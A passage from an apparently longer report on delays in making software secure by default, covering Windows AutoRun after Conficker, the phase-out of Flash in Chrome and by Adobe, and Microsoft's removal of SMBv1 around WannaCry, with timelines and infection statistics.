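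The advisory links this repair to CVE-2008-0951. The faulty setting for disabling AutoRun was therefore treated as a vulnerability, though Microsoft maintained that leaving AutoRun on was not one.

### The new default in Windows 7

Microsoft announced the safer default on 28 April 2009, about three months after Conficker began spreading widely. It had already described the change to hardware makers in a newsletter dated 24 April (Microsoft, 2009). Microsoft made the change because malware that spread through AutoRun had increased markedly since the start of 2009 (Christopher, 2009). Cohen reported that malware able to spread through AutoRun made up 17.7% of infections in the second half of 2008 at companies using Microsoft's security software, more than any other category. In November 2009, Microsoft (2009) reported that worm infections in companies had risen by nearly 100% in the first half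 of the year.

In Windows 7, the AutoPlay menu no longer displayed entries from a USB drive's autorun.inf file. Cohen explained that Windows could not determine whether the manufacturer, the user or malware had written an entry. Users could still open the drive and start a program by hand. The change appeared in the release candidate, a late test version, in May 2009 and in the general release in October.

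Microsoft left the default for CDs and DVDs unchanged, reasoning that malware generally can't copy itself onto a finished disc. A reader commenting on Cohen's post objected that malware had often used discs, and named three families that put themselves in the folder where Windows collects files for burning, so that they ended up on any CD the user made. Shostack wrote in 2011 that Microsoft had not seen malware exploit the remaining CD feature. Neither gave figures, but USB sticks were clearly the bigger problem by then.

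The exemption for CDs also covered USB sticks that presented themselves to Windows as CD drives. Manufacturers did this with a technology called U3 so that their software would start automatically. This was a known loophole. In April 2007 a commenter on Schneier's blog, who signed as "some 14 year old kid", described changing the software on a U3 stick and using it to install antivirus programs on ten school computers in less than a minute, a method that could also have installed malware.

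Some readers of Cohen's post wanted Microsoft to remove AutoRun altogether. Others complained that customers would no longer be able to set up a mobile modem just by plugging it in, or that programs carried on a USB stick would be harder to launch. A developer proposed that Windows check programs for a digital signature instead of blocking them all. Another reader supplied clients who wanted software to install itself from a USB stick without any questions, which is also what a worm's author wants.

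### Sixteen more months for XP and Vista

In April 2009 Microsoft also promised the change for XP and Vista, and it released an update on 25 August. Hasse (2009) confirms the date in *AutoPlay Windows 7 behavior backported*. Shostack later gave the date as November 2009, but Microsoft's archive page *Autorun* dates Hasse's post to 11 September. At first the update was available only from Microsoft's Download Center, so users had to know about it and look for it.

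On 8 February 2011 Microsoft began to offer the AutoRun update through Windows Update. Shostack called it an "Important, non-security update", and Windows normally installs important updates automatically. The next day a researcher at the security company F-Secure found it among the optional updates, which users had to select by hand. Sean (2011), in *Restrict USB Autorun*, recommended that they do so. Sean (2011), in *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, quotes Microsoft's correction, which attributed the confusion to a miscommunication. The update was optional on XP "for the moment", and Microsoft planned to change this over the next few weeks. On 22 February it changed the delivery settings so that computers with automatic updating typically installed the update without any action by the user.

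### Shostack's explanation

Shostack explained the wait on the day the update reached Windows Update. Microsoft did not want to switch AutoRun off without first talking to the companies that relied on it, because the feature worked as designed and had "very real positive uses". Those partners raised concerns, though most understood the reasons. Some adopted U3, and others told their customers how to start the software by hand. Jerry Bryant, a manager in Microsoft's security response team, similarly told The Register that the company had waited until the industry agreed it was time.

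The other part of the explanation was data. Shostack had been studying how Windows computers get infected, and a large proportion of the infected computers had malware that used AutoRun. He could not say that AutoRun had caused those infections, because most of these worms spread in several ways. To deal with this, Microsoft's researchers later divided each malware family's infections equally among its known methods of spreading. If 100 computers had Conficker, they counted 25 for the coding flaw, 25 for password guessing, 25 for USB drives and 25 for network drives.

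By this method, AutoRun accounted for 43% of the infections that Microsoft analysed in its *Security Intelligence Report* in the first half of 2011, and coding flaws for about 6%. The equal split is arbitrary, and the computers in the sample probably had up-to-date patches, which lowers the share for coding flaws. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the monthly patches addressed a much smaller part of the problem than this one default accounted for.

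Windows 7 let Microsoft compare millions of computers that had the new default with those that had the old one. *Breaking up the Romance between Malware and Autorun* (2011), by Holly Stewart of Microsoft's malware team, made this comparison. In an average month of 2010, about 9% of Windows 7 users with Microsoft's free antivirus program encountered one of the main AutoRun worms, compared with 13% of XP users, but XP users were nearly 10 times as likely to be infected. Stewart cautioned that the cause was hard to prove because Windows 7 differed from XP in many other ways, but called the team's analysis "pivotal" in the decision.

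This explains reasonably well why Microsoft could not be certain in 2009, but it is a weaker defence of keeping the update on the Download Center for almost 18 months. Microsoft knew by April 2009 that AutoRun malware was the largest category of infections in companies, and it was already confident enough to change the default for every Windows 7 customer. But buyers of a new version expect some things to work differently, while an automatic update changes a computer that its owner expected to stay the same. Shostack made much the same point when he wrote that changing a running system is "never a trivial thing". Microsoft also provided a tool to undo the update for customers who preferred the old behaviour.

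### What happened to infections

By May 2011, more than 500 million computers had installed the AutoRun update. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reported that infections per scanned computer had by then fallen by 59% on XP and 74% on Vista, compared with 2010. The infection figures come from the Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that Microsoft distributes every month and that ran on more than 600 million computers.

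Comparing infections with the whole of 2010 could hide a decline that began before the update. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) gives the changes since January 2011, the month before the update. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* adds two versions of Windows that did not receive the update. XP Service Pack 2 was no longer supported, and Windows 7 already had the safer default. The last column in the table below, from Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report*, covers Rimecud, one of the worms that used AutoRun most.

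| Version | Received the update | AutoRun malware infections, January to May 2011 | Change in Rimecud infections per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 2 | No | Little change | Not published |
| XP Service Pack 3 | Yes | Down 62% | −2.7 |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | Yes | Down 68% | −1.3 |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | Yes | Down 82% | −2.2 |
| Windows 7 | No, already had the change | Little change | −0.1 |

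XP Service Pack 2 is the more useful comparison because computers running it kept the old default after February 2011. If the worms had been dying out for some other reason, infections should have fallen on those computers too. The comparison is imperfect, because people still using an unsupported version probably looked after their computers less carefully.

Windows 7 had few of these infections to begin with, so they could hardly have fallen much. Its overall infection rate rose in the second quarter of 2011, mainly because of several families of viruses and worms, most of which also increased on XP and Vista. Because malware in general was not declining, the update is by far the most likely cause of the drop.

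The update may also have protected people who never installed it. Stewart noticed that blocked infection attempts fell on computers that already had Microsoft's antivirus software, and compared this to the effect of less second-hand smoke. Bryant attributed the fall to fewer infected computers spreading the worms. That explanation is plausible but hard to reconcile with the lack of change on XP Service Pack 2. Microsoft's antivirus products also detected more generic AutoRun worms in the second quarter of 2011 (3.68 million) than in the last quarter of 2010 (2.62 million), though growth in the number of users of those products could account for some of the increase.

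According to The Register, XP and Vista had 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the update than in the three months before. At that rate, leaving the update optional for 18 months allowed nearly eight million additional infections. This estimate is crude because the worms were not equally common throughout the period.

Some infections continued because the malware had other ways to spread, according to Stewart in Help Net Security's *Huge decline of Autorun-abusing malware*. In December 2012, antivirus companies warned of another wave of AutoRun malware, which experts attributed to unpatched computers, shared folders and social media (Computerworld's *Security firms warn of spreading Windows AutoRun malware* (2012)). Years later, Conficker was still among the malware Trend Micro detected most often, although its AutoRun trick no longer worked on current versions of Windows.

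### The five dates

Counting from about 2005, Microsoft took roughly four years to introduce the new default and about six to change existing installations. Counting from January 2009, these changes took nine months and just over two years, respectively. The change to existing installations is dated to 22 February 2011 rather than 8 February because many XP users had to select the update themselves until then.

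| Step | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First exploitation (start point A) | About 2005 | SillyFDC worm spreads on removable drives, according to later accounts |
| Mass exploitation (start point B) | January 2009 | Conficker variant that uses USB drives spreads worldwide |
| Commitment (end point 1) | 28 April 2009 | Microsoft announces that Windows will stop offering AutoRun programs from USB drives |
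| New default (end point 2) | October 2009 | Windows 7 goes on sale with the safer setting |
| Installed-base change (end point 3) | 22 February 2011 | XP and Vista computers with automatic updating begin to install the change without user action |

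## 2008 to 2021: Flash

Adobe made the Flash plug-in, but the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Internet Explorer chose how their browsers handled pages that used it. Microsoft, by contrast, both made Office macros and AutoRun and chose their defaults. Attackers were exploiting Flash by May 2008. Almost nine years later, in February 2017, Google made Chrome ask all its users before running Flash on an unfamiliar site. Adobe kept distributing the plug-in until the end of 2020.

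### How a web page could run Flash

Flash was a plug-in, a separate program that a browser loads to handle files it can't handle itself. It played SWF files, which could contain an animation, a video or a game, along with code in Flash's own language, ActionScript. In 2014, 80% of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash every day, according to Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*.

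By default, the browser ran a SWF file as soon as the page loaded. The file often came from someone other than the site's owner, such as an advertising company that placed banners on the site or a criminal who had broken into it. Victims of macro viruses had to open a document and victims of AutoRun worms had to plug in a drive, but victims of Flash exploits only had to visit a page. Users often couldn't tell that Flash was running. By August 2016, more than 90% of Flash on the web loaded behind the scenes for tasks such as page analytics, according to Google's *Flash and Chrome*.

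### Misuse before 2008

The first Flash virus dates from January 2002, but it had no known victims. Hypponen (2002), a researcher at F-Secure, explained that it could spread only if someone downloaded an infected file, put it in a folder with clean SWF files and ran it by hand.

Attacks using Flash had real victims by July 2006, when a worm spread through the social network MySpace. DShield's *A Few Thoughts on the Recent MySpace Worm* describes a Flash object in a victim's profile that sent each visitor to another page, where a script added the worm to the visitor's own profile. The worm installed nothing on anyone's computer. On 17 July, Willison (2006) linked to an explanation of the attack and wondered whether it meant the end of Flash badges, small Flash objects that people embedded in their pages. Other attackers had used the same weakness in MySpace to steal passwords since at least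 February 2006.

Malicious advertisements followed in 2007, reaching the servers of large advertising companies such as DoubleClick from 22 September, according to eWeek's *Online publishers powerless against RBNs malicious ads*. eWeek's *DoubleClick Serves Up Vast Malware Blitz* reports that some victims saw endless false warnings of an infection until they paid $30 to $40 for a worthless security program. By 6 December, Salusky (2007) was calling SWF files the most popular route for malicious advertising in *Malvertising*. Virus Bulletin's *Inside rogue Flash ads* (2008) analysed a banner from one family of these ads and found only a link to a web page, which led through several others to the malware.

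In these cases Flash worked as designed and sent the browser to another address, as web pages routinely do. The attacks of May 2008 used the plug-in itself to install software, so this report dates first exploitation from then. That choice is disputable, since a browser that blocked Flash would have stopped the earlier attacks too. Starting with the MySpace worm would add 22 months to the delays.

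### The attacks of May 2008

On 28 May 2008, US-CERT (2008) warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Flash Player 9 to install malicious software. The flaw, CVE-2007-0071, was a coding mistake found by the researcher Mark Dowd. Some people at first feared it was a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists, but Adobe had already patched it.

The attackers used SQL injection, a way of slipping commands to a website's database, to add code to legitimate sites. The code sent visitors to a server with a malicious SWF file that exploited the flaw. Within days, thousands of sites were delivering these files, and the attackers were after passwords for the online game World of Warcraft, according to Virus Bulletin's *Flash exploit used to steal gaming passwords* (2008). The article warned that "careful surfing" would not help.

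In *New Exploits of Critical Flash Player Flaw*, Jackson analysed 18 exploit variants on 27 May, when no major antivirus program detected the malicious SWF file. He called them the first known public exploits of this flaw, so attackers may have exploited other Flash flaws earlier.

US-CERT reminded users to patch Flash separately in each browser they used. It also suggested configuring browsers to block Flash, for example with the Firefox add-ons NoScript and Flashblock. Flash still ran automatically for users who didn't set up blocking themselves.

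### Exploit kits

By 2015 criminals could rent an exploit kit, a package of ready-made attacks. The kit identifies each visitor's browser and plug-ins and selects the attack most likely to work. Recorded Future's *Gone in a Flash* reports that eight of the ten flaws exploit kits used most between January and September 2015 were in Flash. Its follow-up, *New Kit, Same Player*, reports six of ten for the year to mid-November 2016.

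Recorded Future, a security company, ranked each flaw by how many references on the web, including criminal forums, linked it to an exploit kit. The ranking measures how much people wrote about a flaw, which may differ from how many computers attackers infected through it. The top-ranked flaw had 410 references. Attackers were exploiting it as early as December 2014, and Adobe patched it on 2 February 2015.

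The number of victims is harder to establish. In October 2015, Cisco disrupted servers that handled up to half the activity of Angler, one of the most popular exploit kits. The servers had reportedly targeted up to 90,000 people a day and brought in more than $30 million a year. Angler also exploited flaws in other software, so only some of those people faced a Flash attack.

### July 2015

In early July 2015 someone broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware, and published 400 GB of its files. The files revealed three Flash flaws that had no patch. Adobe fixed the first on 8 July, about two days after the leak. Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days* describes how criminals added the exploit for that flaw to several exploit kits. The other two flaws had no patch for several days.

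On 13 July Mozilla blocked every version of Flash in Firefox. Pages could no longer start it automatically, but users could still click to run it. Mozilla normally blocked a plug-in only when a safer version was available, according to Willis (2015) in *Flash blocking, exploits, and replacements*, but this time there was none. Mozilla had already used its blocklist against Flash six times that year. The block was to last only until Adobe fixed the flaws, although many news outlets reported a permanent ban. Because it was temporary, it does not count as a new default.

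The previous weekend Alex Stamos, Facebook's new security chief, had urged Adobe on Twitter to set an end date for Flash. He wanted browser makers to disable the plug-in that day, even if it was 18 months off, because he thought a single date was the only way to get everyone off Flash at once. Facebook still used Flash for embedded videos. Gruber (2015), a technology writer, replied that Adobe's help would be nice but wasn't necessary. Apple had never allowed browser plug-ins on the iPhone, and he thought Flash would die quickly if a few desktop browsers did the same.

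eWeek's *Mozilla Blocks Flash in Firefox Thanks to Unpatched Zero-Days* (2015) pointed out that this was harder for Chrome and Internet Explorer 11, which came with Flash built in. Their users got Flash updates along with the browser, but they were also exposed by default whenever Flash had an unpatched flaw.

This report dates mass exploitation of Flash from July 2015, when attacks were clearly both widespread and widely publicized. That date is probably too late, because exploit kits had been using Flash for months and the 2008 attacks had already involved thousands of sites, though nobody published a count of victims. The true date is somewhere between 2008 and July 2015, so delays measured from July 2015 are minimums.

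### Paused for the sake of the battery

Google had begun to restrict Flash a month before the leak. On 4 June 2015, Li (2015) announced in *Better battery life for your laptop* that a test version of Chrome would pause Flash content that wasn't central to a page, such as an animation beside an article, until the user clicked on it. On 3 September, Schoen (2015) wrote in *Chrome improvements for a faster and more efficient web* that Google would turn this on for everyone over the next few weeks, and that it extended battery life by up to 15%.

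The 2015 pause offered little protection against a determined attacker. Chrome paused content smaller than 300 by 400 pixels but exempted files of 5 by 5 pixels or less, which advertisers used to check whether an ad was visible, according to Chromium's *Flash Roadmap*. An exploit doesn't have to be visible, so a criminal could presumably have used a tiny file. In September 2016 Google ended the exemption for tiny files from other sites, but by oversight it still exempted hidden files with no size. It scheduled that exemption for removal in June 2017. This report therefore doesn't count the 2015 pause as the secure-by-default change.

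### HTML5 by default

That change began with a message to Chrome developers on 9 May 2016. In *Intent to implement*, LaForge (2016) explained that Chrome would stop reporting to websites that it had Flash. A site with both Flash and HTML5 versions would then deliver the HTML5 one. HTML5 is the version of the web's standard language that lets a browser play video and animation without a plug-in. If a site needed Flash, Chrome would ask the user once whether to allow it there and save the answer.

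LaForge, a manager on the Chrome team, planned to exempt the ten sites with the most Flash use, including YouTube, Facebook and Yahoo, for one year. One reader objected that Yahoo had recently been involved in one of the largest malicious advertising campaigns, and that being in the top ten didn't make a site trustworthy. Game developers worried about losing Flash. One said his company owed its success to Flash and asked whether Google meant to remove it altogether, because he would need time to rewrite his games. Google announced Flash's removal in July 2017, 14 months later.

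In September 2016, *(Update) Intent to Implement* (LaForge, 2016) replaced the list of ten sites with the site engagement score, which Chrome already kept for each user. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how often and for how long the user visits a site. Chrome would ask about Flash only on sites with a score below a threshold, and Google would raise the threshold over time. LaForge's stated aim was to reduce the effect on the sites people visited most.

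The restriction still worked badly in testing. That October, a developer at a large gaming company reported that some of its games failed to load, with no explanation, and another found that the popular game FarmVille 2 displayed only a white screen. LaForge asked for examples, and Google kept to its December release date.

### How the threshold spread the disruption

Deily (2016) set out the schedule on 9 December in *Roll-out plan for HTML5 by Default*. Google would turn the change on for 1% of people using the ordinary version of Chrome within days and for everyone in February 2017. By October, all sites would need permission to run Flash, a stage LaForge had previously planned to reach by the second quarter of that year.

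In January the threshold was 1, so Chrome asked only about sites the user had never visited. It doubled every month to reach 32 in June. Google planned to leave it there over the summer, then raise it to 64 in September and finally to 100 in October.

Someone might play a Flash game every evening on a site with a score of 70 and have looked once at a restaurant's Flash menu on a site with a score of 1. Chrome would start asking before it ran Flash on the restaurant's site in February, and on the game site in October. Each user therefore saw a few extra questions a month instead of dozens in one week, and the first ones were about sites they rarely used. Owners of game sites got several more months to prepare because their regular visitors had high scores. Google could also test each step. At one point it set the threshold at 4 for 87.5% of users and 8 for the rest, to measure the effect before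 raising it for everyone.

Microsoft turned on the Office macro block for the Current Channel within weeks, then withdrew it when customers complained. Chromium's roadmap for Flash lists no rollback. Flash was also losing users quickly by then, so the threshold may be only part of the reason.

The method had a security weakness. A high score shows that someone likes a site, but not whether attackers have broken into it. In 2008 attackers had put their code on legitimate sites that people already trusted, and for most of 2017 Chrome still ran Flash on sites of this kind without asking.

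The roadmap set target dates for later steps that would remove the remaining choices. From September 2018, Chrome would ask again each time the user restarted the browser. In July 2019, it would disable Flash by default, so that users had to turn it on in the settings before Chrome would ask. Chrome 88 would remove Flash in January 2021.

### Was it about security?

Google rarely put security first when it explained these changes. In June 2015 Li mentioned only battery life, and in May 2016 LaForge cited faster loading, lower power use and the maturity of HTML5. In August 2016 Google listed security alongside power and speed, and in December Deily promised a "safer, more power-efficient experience".

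The Chrome security team's quarterly updates on Chromium for 2015 and 2016 are consistent with this. They describe the team's work on Flash as sandboxing, which confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over can't easily reach the rest of the computer. In October 2016 the team released a stronger Flash sandbox for Windows 10, which soon stopped a real attack that used a previously unknown Flash flaw. The 2016 updates cover dozens of projects, but not HTML5 by Default.

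The restrictions on Flash were thus probably a performance project that also improved security. The evidence is not conclusive, because the security team reported mainly on its own work, and Google was working with Adobe on the changes and may have preferred to talk about battery life rather than a partner's security record. But Google announced the first restriction before the Hacking Team leak and did not mention the leak in any of these posts, which supports the performance explanation.

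Google could also measure the gains in speed and battery life, and every user might notice them. People don't notice an attack that was prevented, but longer battery life makes up for an occasional prompt about a game.

### Adobe's end date

Adobe announced on 25 July 2017 that it would stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020. Its stated reason, in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content*, was that open standards such as HTML5, WebGL and WebAssembly had matured enough to replace plug-ins. Adobe mentioned security only to promise regular patches until the end date.

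Adobe gave long notice for its customers' sake. Adobe's Govind Balakrishnan told Vanian (2017), in *Adobe Plans to Kill the Flash Media Player*, that many companies still relied on Flash, mostly for games and education, and that moving games to new formats could take a few more years. He expected no effect on Adobe's finances. However, Adobe planned to act faster in some countries where people were distributing outdated, unlicensed copies.

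By then, the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a Flash site each day had already fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. Krebs on Security (2017) found the speed of the decline remarkable, particularly among browser makers. Stamos had proposed an end date perhaps 18 months away, which would have been January 2017. Adobe's date was almost four years later.

### Which company was the vendor?

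The case for Adobe is that it wrote the code, knew about the attacks and supplied the patches. Firefox users also got Flash from Adobe. Adobe could have made the player itself ask before running a file, which would have protected users of every browser.

But the setting that exposed people was in the browser, which ran Flash without asking. Google could change it without Adobe's agreement, as Gruber had argued, and did so more than five months before Adobe announced an end date. Google also shipped Flash inside Chrome and delivered its updates, which made Google a vendor of Flash in the ordinary sense. Google can't be held responsible for the whole period, because it released Chrome only in September 2008, a few months after the first attacks.

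The table therefore lists Adobe and Google separately. Chrome's dates are the better measure of how soon a company can protect people from a component someone else makes. Adobe's dates show how much longer people would have waited for Adobe to protect them.

Apple acted before Google. In September 2016 a developer replying to LaForge noted that Safari 10 had just turned Flash off by default, with no exceptions for favourite sites. Mozilla planned to block Flash by default in 2017, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Chrome To 'De-Emphasize' Flash Starting Next Month*. Using Safari's change as the endpoint instead of Google's would shorten the delay to a new default by about five months.

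### The five dates

This report dates Chrome's new default to February 2017, when the restriction reached all users. Chrome had no engagement scores for people who installed it then, so it asked them about Flash on every new site. Existing users kept their exemptions for familiar sites until October, so the report dates the installed-base change to that month. A stricter standard would use July 2019, when Flash was due to be off altogether, and would add almost two and a half years to the delay for the new default.

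Adobe never released a version of Flash that was off by default, so this report dates the change to the day Adobe stopped distributing the player. From 12 January 2021 the player also blocked Flash content. Otherwise, old copies would have kept running without patches.

Chrome's new default came 8 years and 9 months after first exploitation and 1 year and 7 months after July 2015. Adobe's came 12 years and 7 months after first exploitation and almost five and a half years after July 2015.

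| Vendor | First exploitation (start point A) | Mass exploitation (start point B) | Commitment (end point 1) | New default (end point 2) | Installed-base change (end point 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe (Flash Player) | May 2008 | July 2015 | 25 July 2017 | 31 December 2020 | 12 January 2021 |
| Google (Chrome) | May 2008 | July 2015 | 9 May 2016 | February 2017 | October 2017 |

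## 2013 to 2018: SMBv1 file sharing

Microsoft stopped installing all of SMBv1 by default in October 2017, five months after the WannaCry worm used it to spread around the world. This is the shortest delay of the four cases when counted from the mass outbreak. But Microsoft had been preparing the change for years, so the delay is a poor measure of how quickly it reacts to an attack.

### What SMBv1 does

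Windows uses Server Message Block (SMB) to share files and printers. Its SMB client opens files on other computers, and its SMB server lets other computers open files on the local one. An ordinary office PC can therefore act as a server.

According to *SMB is Dead, Long Live SMB!* (Kehr, 2020), a post on Microsoft's storage blog, IBM produced the first version of SMB in 1983 and designed it for closed office networks. Microsoft redesigned the protocol from the ground up for SMB2, which it introduced with Windows Vista. SMB3, introduced with Windows 8, differs much less from SMB2, and the engineers called it SMB 2.2 until the marketing team renamed it.

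The newer versions work better over slow connections and can recover from an interruption, and SMB3 can encrypt files as they travel. SMBv1 relies on MD5, an old algorithm with several known weaknesses, according to a copy of a US military security checklist on STIG Viewer (2026). Two computers running Vista or later did not need SMBv1. Microsoft left it on to support older computers and other companies' printers, scanners and storage devices.

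### Forcing a computer back to the old version

When two computers connect, the client sends a list of the SMB versions it supports. The server picks the newest one that both support, or drops the connection if they have none in common. The client therefore relies on the server's answer being accurate.

Ned Pyle, the Microsoft manager responsible for SMB, explained in *Stop using SMB1* (2016) how an attacker can make a computer that supports SMB3 use SMBv1 instead. If a laptop and a company file server both support SMB3, an attacker on the same network can pose as the server and refuse every version except SMBv1. The laptop then falls back to SMBv1, loses the protections of the newer versions and may share its data with the attacker. Removing SMBv1 from the laptop prevents this. Requiring encryption on the shared folder also works, because SMBv1 doesn't support encryption.

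Patching coding flaws would not stop this attack, because the laptop is working as designed. Pyle said the attack was "not theoretical" and that Microsoft had seen it, but he did not say when or name a victim.

### Four years of deprecation

Microsoft deprecated SMBv1 in June 2013. In Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012 R2, it made SMBv1 an optional component that administrators could remove, but left it on by default. Microsoft wrote in its 2015 blog post *The Deprecation of SMB1* that it would consider removing SMBv1 with every new version, but gave no date.

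Windows Server 2003 was the last supported version of Windows that could use only SMBv1. Microsoft ended support for it on 14 July 2015 and released Windows 10 two weeks later with SMBv1 still on by default.

Readers of the 2015 post disagreed about how urgent this was. One thought removal would be "a huge mistake" as long as people used Windows XP, because it would put them off the new version of Windows. An administrator wrote that many programs at work needed SMBv1 but that there was no way to find out which. Microsoft later added a logging feature for this purpose to several versions of Windows Server.

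Pyle's appeal followed on 16 September 2016 and opened with "Stop using SMB1!" written three times. Microsoft had just patched another flaw in SMBv1, and Pyle told readers who needed the patch that still running the protocol was "a much bigger problem". He saw only a few legitimate reasons to keep it, such as supporting an old office printer that saves scans to a shared folder. He had also tweeted that he had gone 700 days without it and nothing had happened.

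All of this was opt-in protection, so anyone who did nothing kept SMBv1, including people who had just bought a new computer.

### The Buckeye attacks, March 2016

Attackers were already exploiting SMBv1 when Pyle wrote his appeal, though this became public only in 2019. *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec, describes how an espionage group of that name attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and an educational institution in Belgium an hour later.

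Buckeye's exploit tool, Bemstour, combined two flaws in Windows. One leaked information about the layout of the computer's memory. The other, CVE-2017-0143, made Windows mistake one type of SMB message for another, which corrupted the memory. Using both, the attackers could run their own code on the computer and install a backdoor called DoublePulsar. Microsoft did not know of either flaw at the time. It patched CVE-2017-0143 in March 2017 and the information leak in March 2019.

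Without evidence of the Buckeye attacks, first exploitation would date from the spring of 2017, only weeks before the mass outbreak. The attacks move that date back by about a year, which lengthens the delay before the new default from roughly six months to a year and a half. They can't have put any pressure on Microsoft to change the default, because Symantec did not report the flaw it had discovered until September 2018, after the default had changed.

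Exploitation probably began even earlier. DoublePulsar came from the Equation Group, an espionage group, and the exploits leaked with it in 2017 are widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack. If so, the Equation Group was already using them by then, but nobody has published the date of that attack.

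### WannaCry and NotPetya

In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch, MS17-010, for the SMBv1 flaws. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of Equation Group tools that included EternalBlue, an exploit for one of those flaws. Criminals could now use it against anyone who had not installed the patch.

On 12 May, WannaCry struck. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue to copy itself from one computer to the next. Victims didn't have to do anything to be infected, not even visit a web page as with Flash. Threatpost reported that it infected more than 200,000 machines in over 150 countries, including computers in British hospitals and European telephone companies. The Hacker News (2017) reported that this took 72 hours.

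WannaCry was mass exploitation, and it happened two months after the patch became available, so releasing a patch was not enough to prevent it. If SMBv1 had been off by default, people who never installed the patch would have been safe from WannaCry's method of spreading.

NotPetya, a wiper (malware that destroys data), followed on 27 June. SonicWall's *Phasing out SMB1* (2017) notes that it too spread through flaws in SMBv1. Microsoft had already announced the new default, so NotPetya can't have prompted it.

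### What changed in Windows 10 version 1709

Pyle announced the change on 1 June 2017, at the end of a blog post listing other companies' products that still needed SMBv1. BornCity's *Microsoft plans to deactivate SMBv1 in Windows 10 V1709* quotes him as saying that Microsoft would remove SMBv1 by default from many editions of Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016 in the next major release. That release, version 1709, came out in October 2017.

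The change to new installations depended on the edition, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 16226 for PC* (2017). Enterprise and Education had no SMBv1. Home and Pro kept the client, so they could still connect to an old storage device, but lost the server component, so no other computer could connect to them through SMBv1. Removing the server component closed the route that WannaCry had used, but it did not stop an attacker from forcing the client back to SMBv1.

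Microsoft then had Windows remove the leftover SMBv1 client from Home and Pro computers that ran for 15 days in total without using it, according to AskWoody's *Win10 1709 and later are supposed to uninstall SMBv1*. People with an old device kept the feature, and the rest lost it without having to decide anything. Unlike Chrome's engagement scores for Flash, this rule distinguished people who needed the feature from those who didn't.

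In July 2018 Pyle acknowledged in a tweet, reproduced by BornCity, that the rule failed on new installations of Pro in the following version, 1803, and on computers that had skipped 1709 when they upgraded. Microsoft corrected the fault in version 1809 later that year.

Some old devices also caused trouble because they supported only SMBv1 and could not answer a request that left it out. File Explorer froze until the request timed out. According to Kehr, Windows then began to list SMBv1 in its requests again, but closed the connection if a device chose it. This prevented the freezes and allowed Windows to tell administrators which devices on their network were out of date.

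The new default applied only to Windows 10 and the matching server version, so it did not change most of the computers that WannaCry could infect. The leaked version of EternalBlue worked only on Windows 7 and Windows XP, although researchers soon adapted it to Windows 10. Windows 7 users had to upgrade or turn off SMBv1 by hand to get the same protection.

### The slowest users

Home users were the last to lose the SMBv1 client. Microsoft began testing Windows 11 Home without it in April 2022, and Pyle (2022) later added to *SMB1 now disabled by default for Windows 11 Home Insider* that the change had shipped in February 2023. Microsoft expected some "consumer pain" and admitted, in a passage quoted in BetaNews' *Microsoft is disabling SMB1 for Windows 11 Home users*, that the people affected were the least likely to understand why a new laptop could not connect to their old networked hard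 drive.

Samba, free software that lets Linux and other systems share files with Windows, also had SMBv1 on by default. Its developers changed the default to off in a preview of version 4.11 in July 2019, two years after WannaCry. VandenBrink (2019), in *Samba Project tells us "What's New"*, noted that existing installations kept their old setting.

Some organisations still use the protocol. Microsoft's *September 9, 2025—KB5065425 (OS Build 25398.1849)* (2025) lists a known issue in which a September 2025 security update broke certain SMBv1 connections. The military checklist for Windows 11, updated in May 2026, still includes a check that SMBv1 is off.

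### Did WannaCry cause the change?

Many news reports presented the new default as a response to WannaCry. bit-tech's *Microsoft to disable SMBv1 in Windows 10 Redstone 3 update* (2017) described it as a way to protect users from the problems behind the outbreak. *Microsoft Ditches SMBv1 Protocol in Windows 10 Preview Build* (Hernandez, 2017) also connected the two, but added that Microsoft had warned about SMBv1 long before.

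Pyle disputed the connection. "It started five years ago," he said in a June 2017 interview that IBTimes UK quotes, which places the decision in about 2012. He dated the public announcement to 2014, although the deprecation notice had appeared in 2013. Microsoft already had internal test versions of Windows 10 Enterprise and Windows Server 2016 without SMBv1. When it released the first public one on 21 June, it called the change part of "a multi-year security plan".

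These statements all date from after the outbreak, when Microsoft had an interest in appearing to have seen the danger coming. The 2013 notice, the 2015 post and the 2016 appeal are better evidence because Microsoft published them before WannaCry. They show that it wanted to get rid of SMBv1, though it did not say in which version of Windows it would do so.

Microsoft probably first removed unused copies of SMBv1 in version 1709, after the outbreak. It presented the removal as new in June 2017, and the notice that AskWoody quotes dates it to version 1709. Kehr wrote that the removal began in version 1703, which came out in April 2017, a month before the outbreak, but he was writing almost three years later and probably had the wrong version in mind.

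WannaCry may have hurried the last steps. Microsoft had gone four years without setting a date, then named a release 20 days after the outbreak. In the June interview, Pyle said the change would not reach public testers "for some time" and called the plan "early guidance" that might still change. bit-tech published those remarks on 19 June, and the public test version came out two days later. Pyle may just have been careful, but Microsoft seems to have brought the schedule forward.

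Most likely, Microsoft would have made the change within a year or so anyway, and WannaCry made it harder to postpone. At the time, Microsoft released a major version of Windows 10 every spring and autumn, so the outbreak is very unlikely to have brought the change forward by more than one or two releases.

The five months therefore mostly measure the wait for the next release. If the same worm had struck in February 2017, the delay would have been eight months, and if it had struck in September, one month, even though Microsoft would have behaved the same way. Including this case in an average makes vendors look faster than they are.

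The four years and four months from deprecation to the new default are a better measure of the obstacles. Microsoft spent much of that time waiting for other companies. Pyle's list of products that needed SMBv1 included devices and software from Canon, Cisco, IBM, Sonos and VMware, according to Redmondmag (2017). It also included products from two security companies, McAfee and Sophos. Sophos was among those that had spent years urging Microsoft to change the default for Office macros.

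### The five dates

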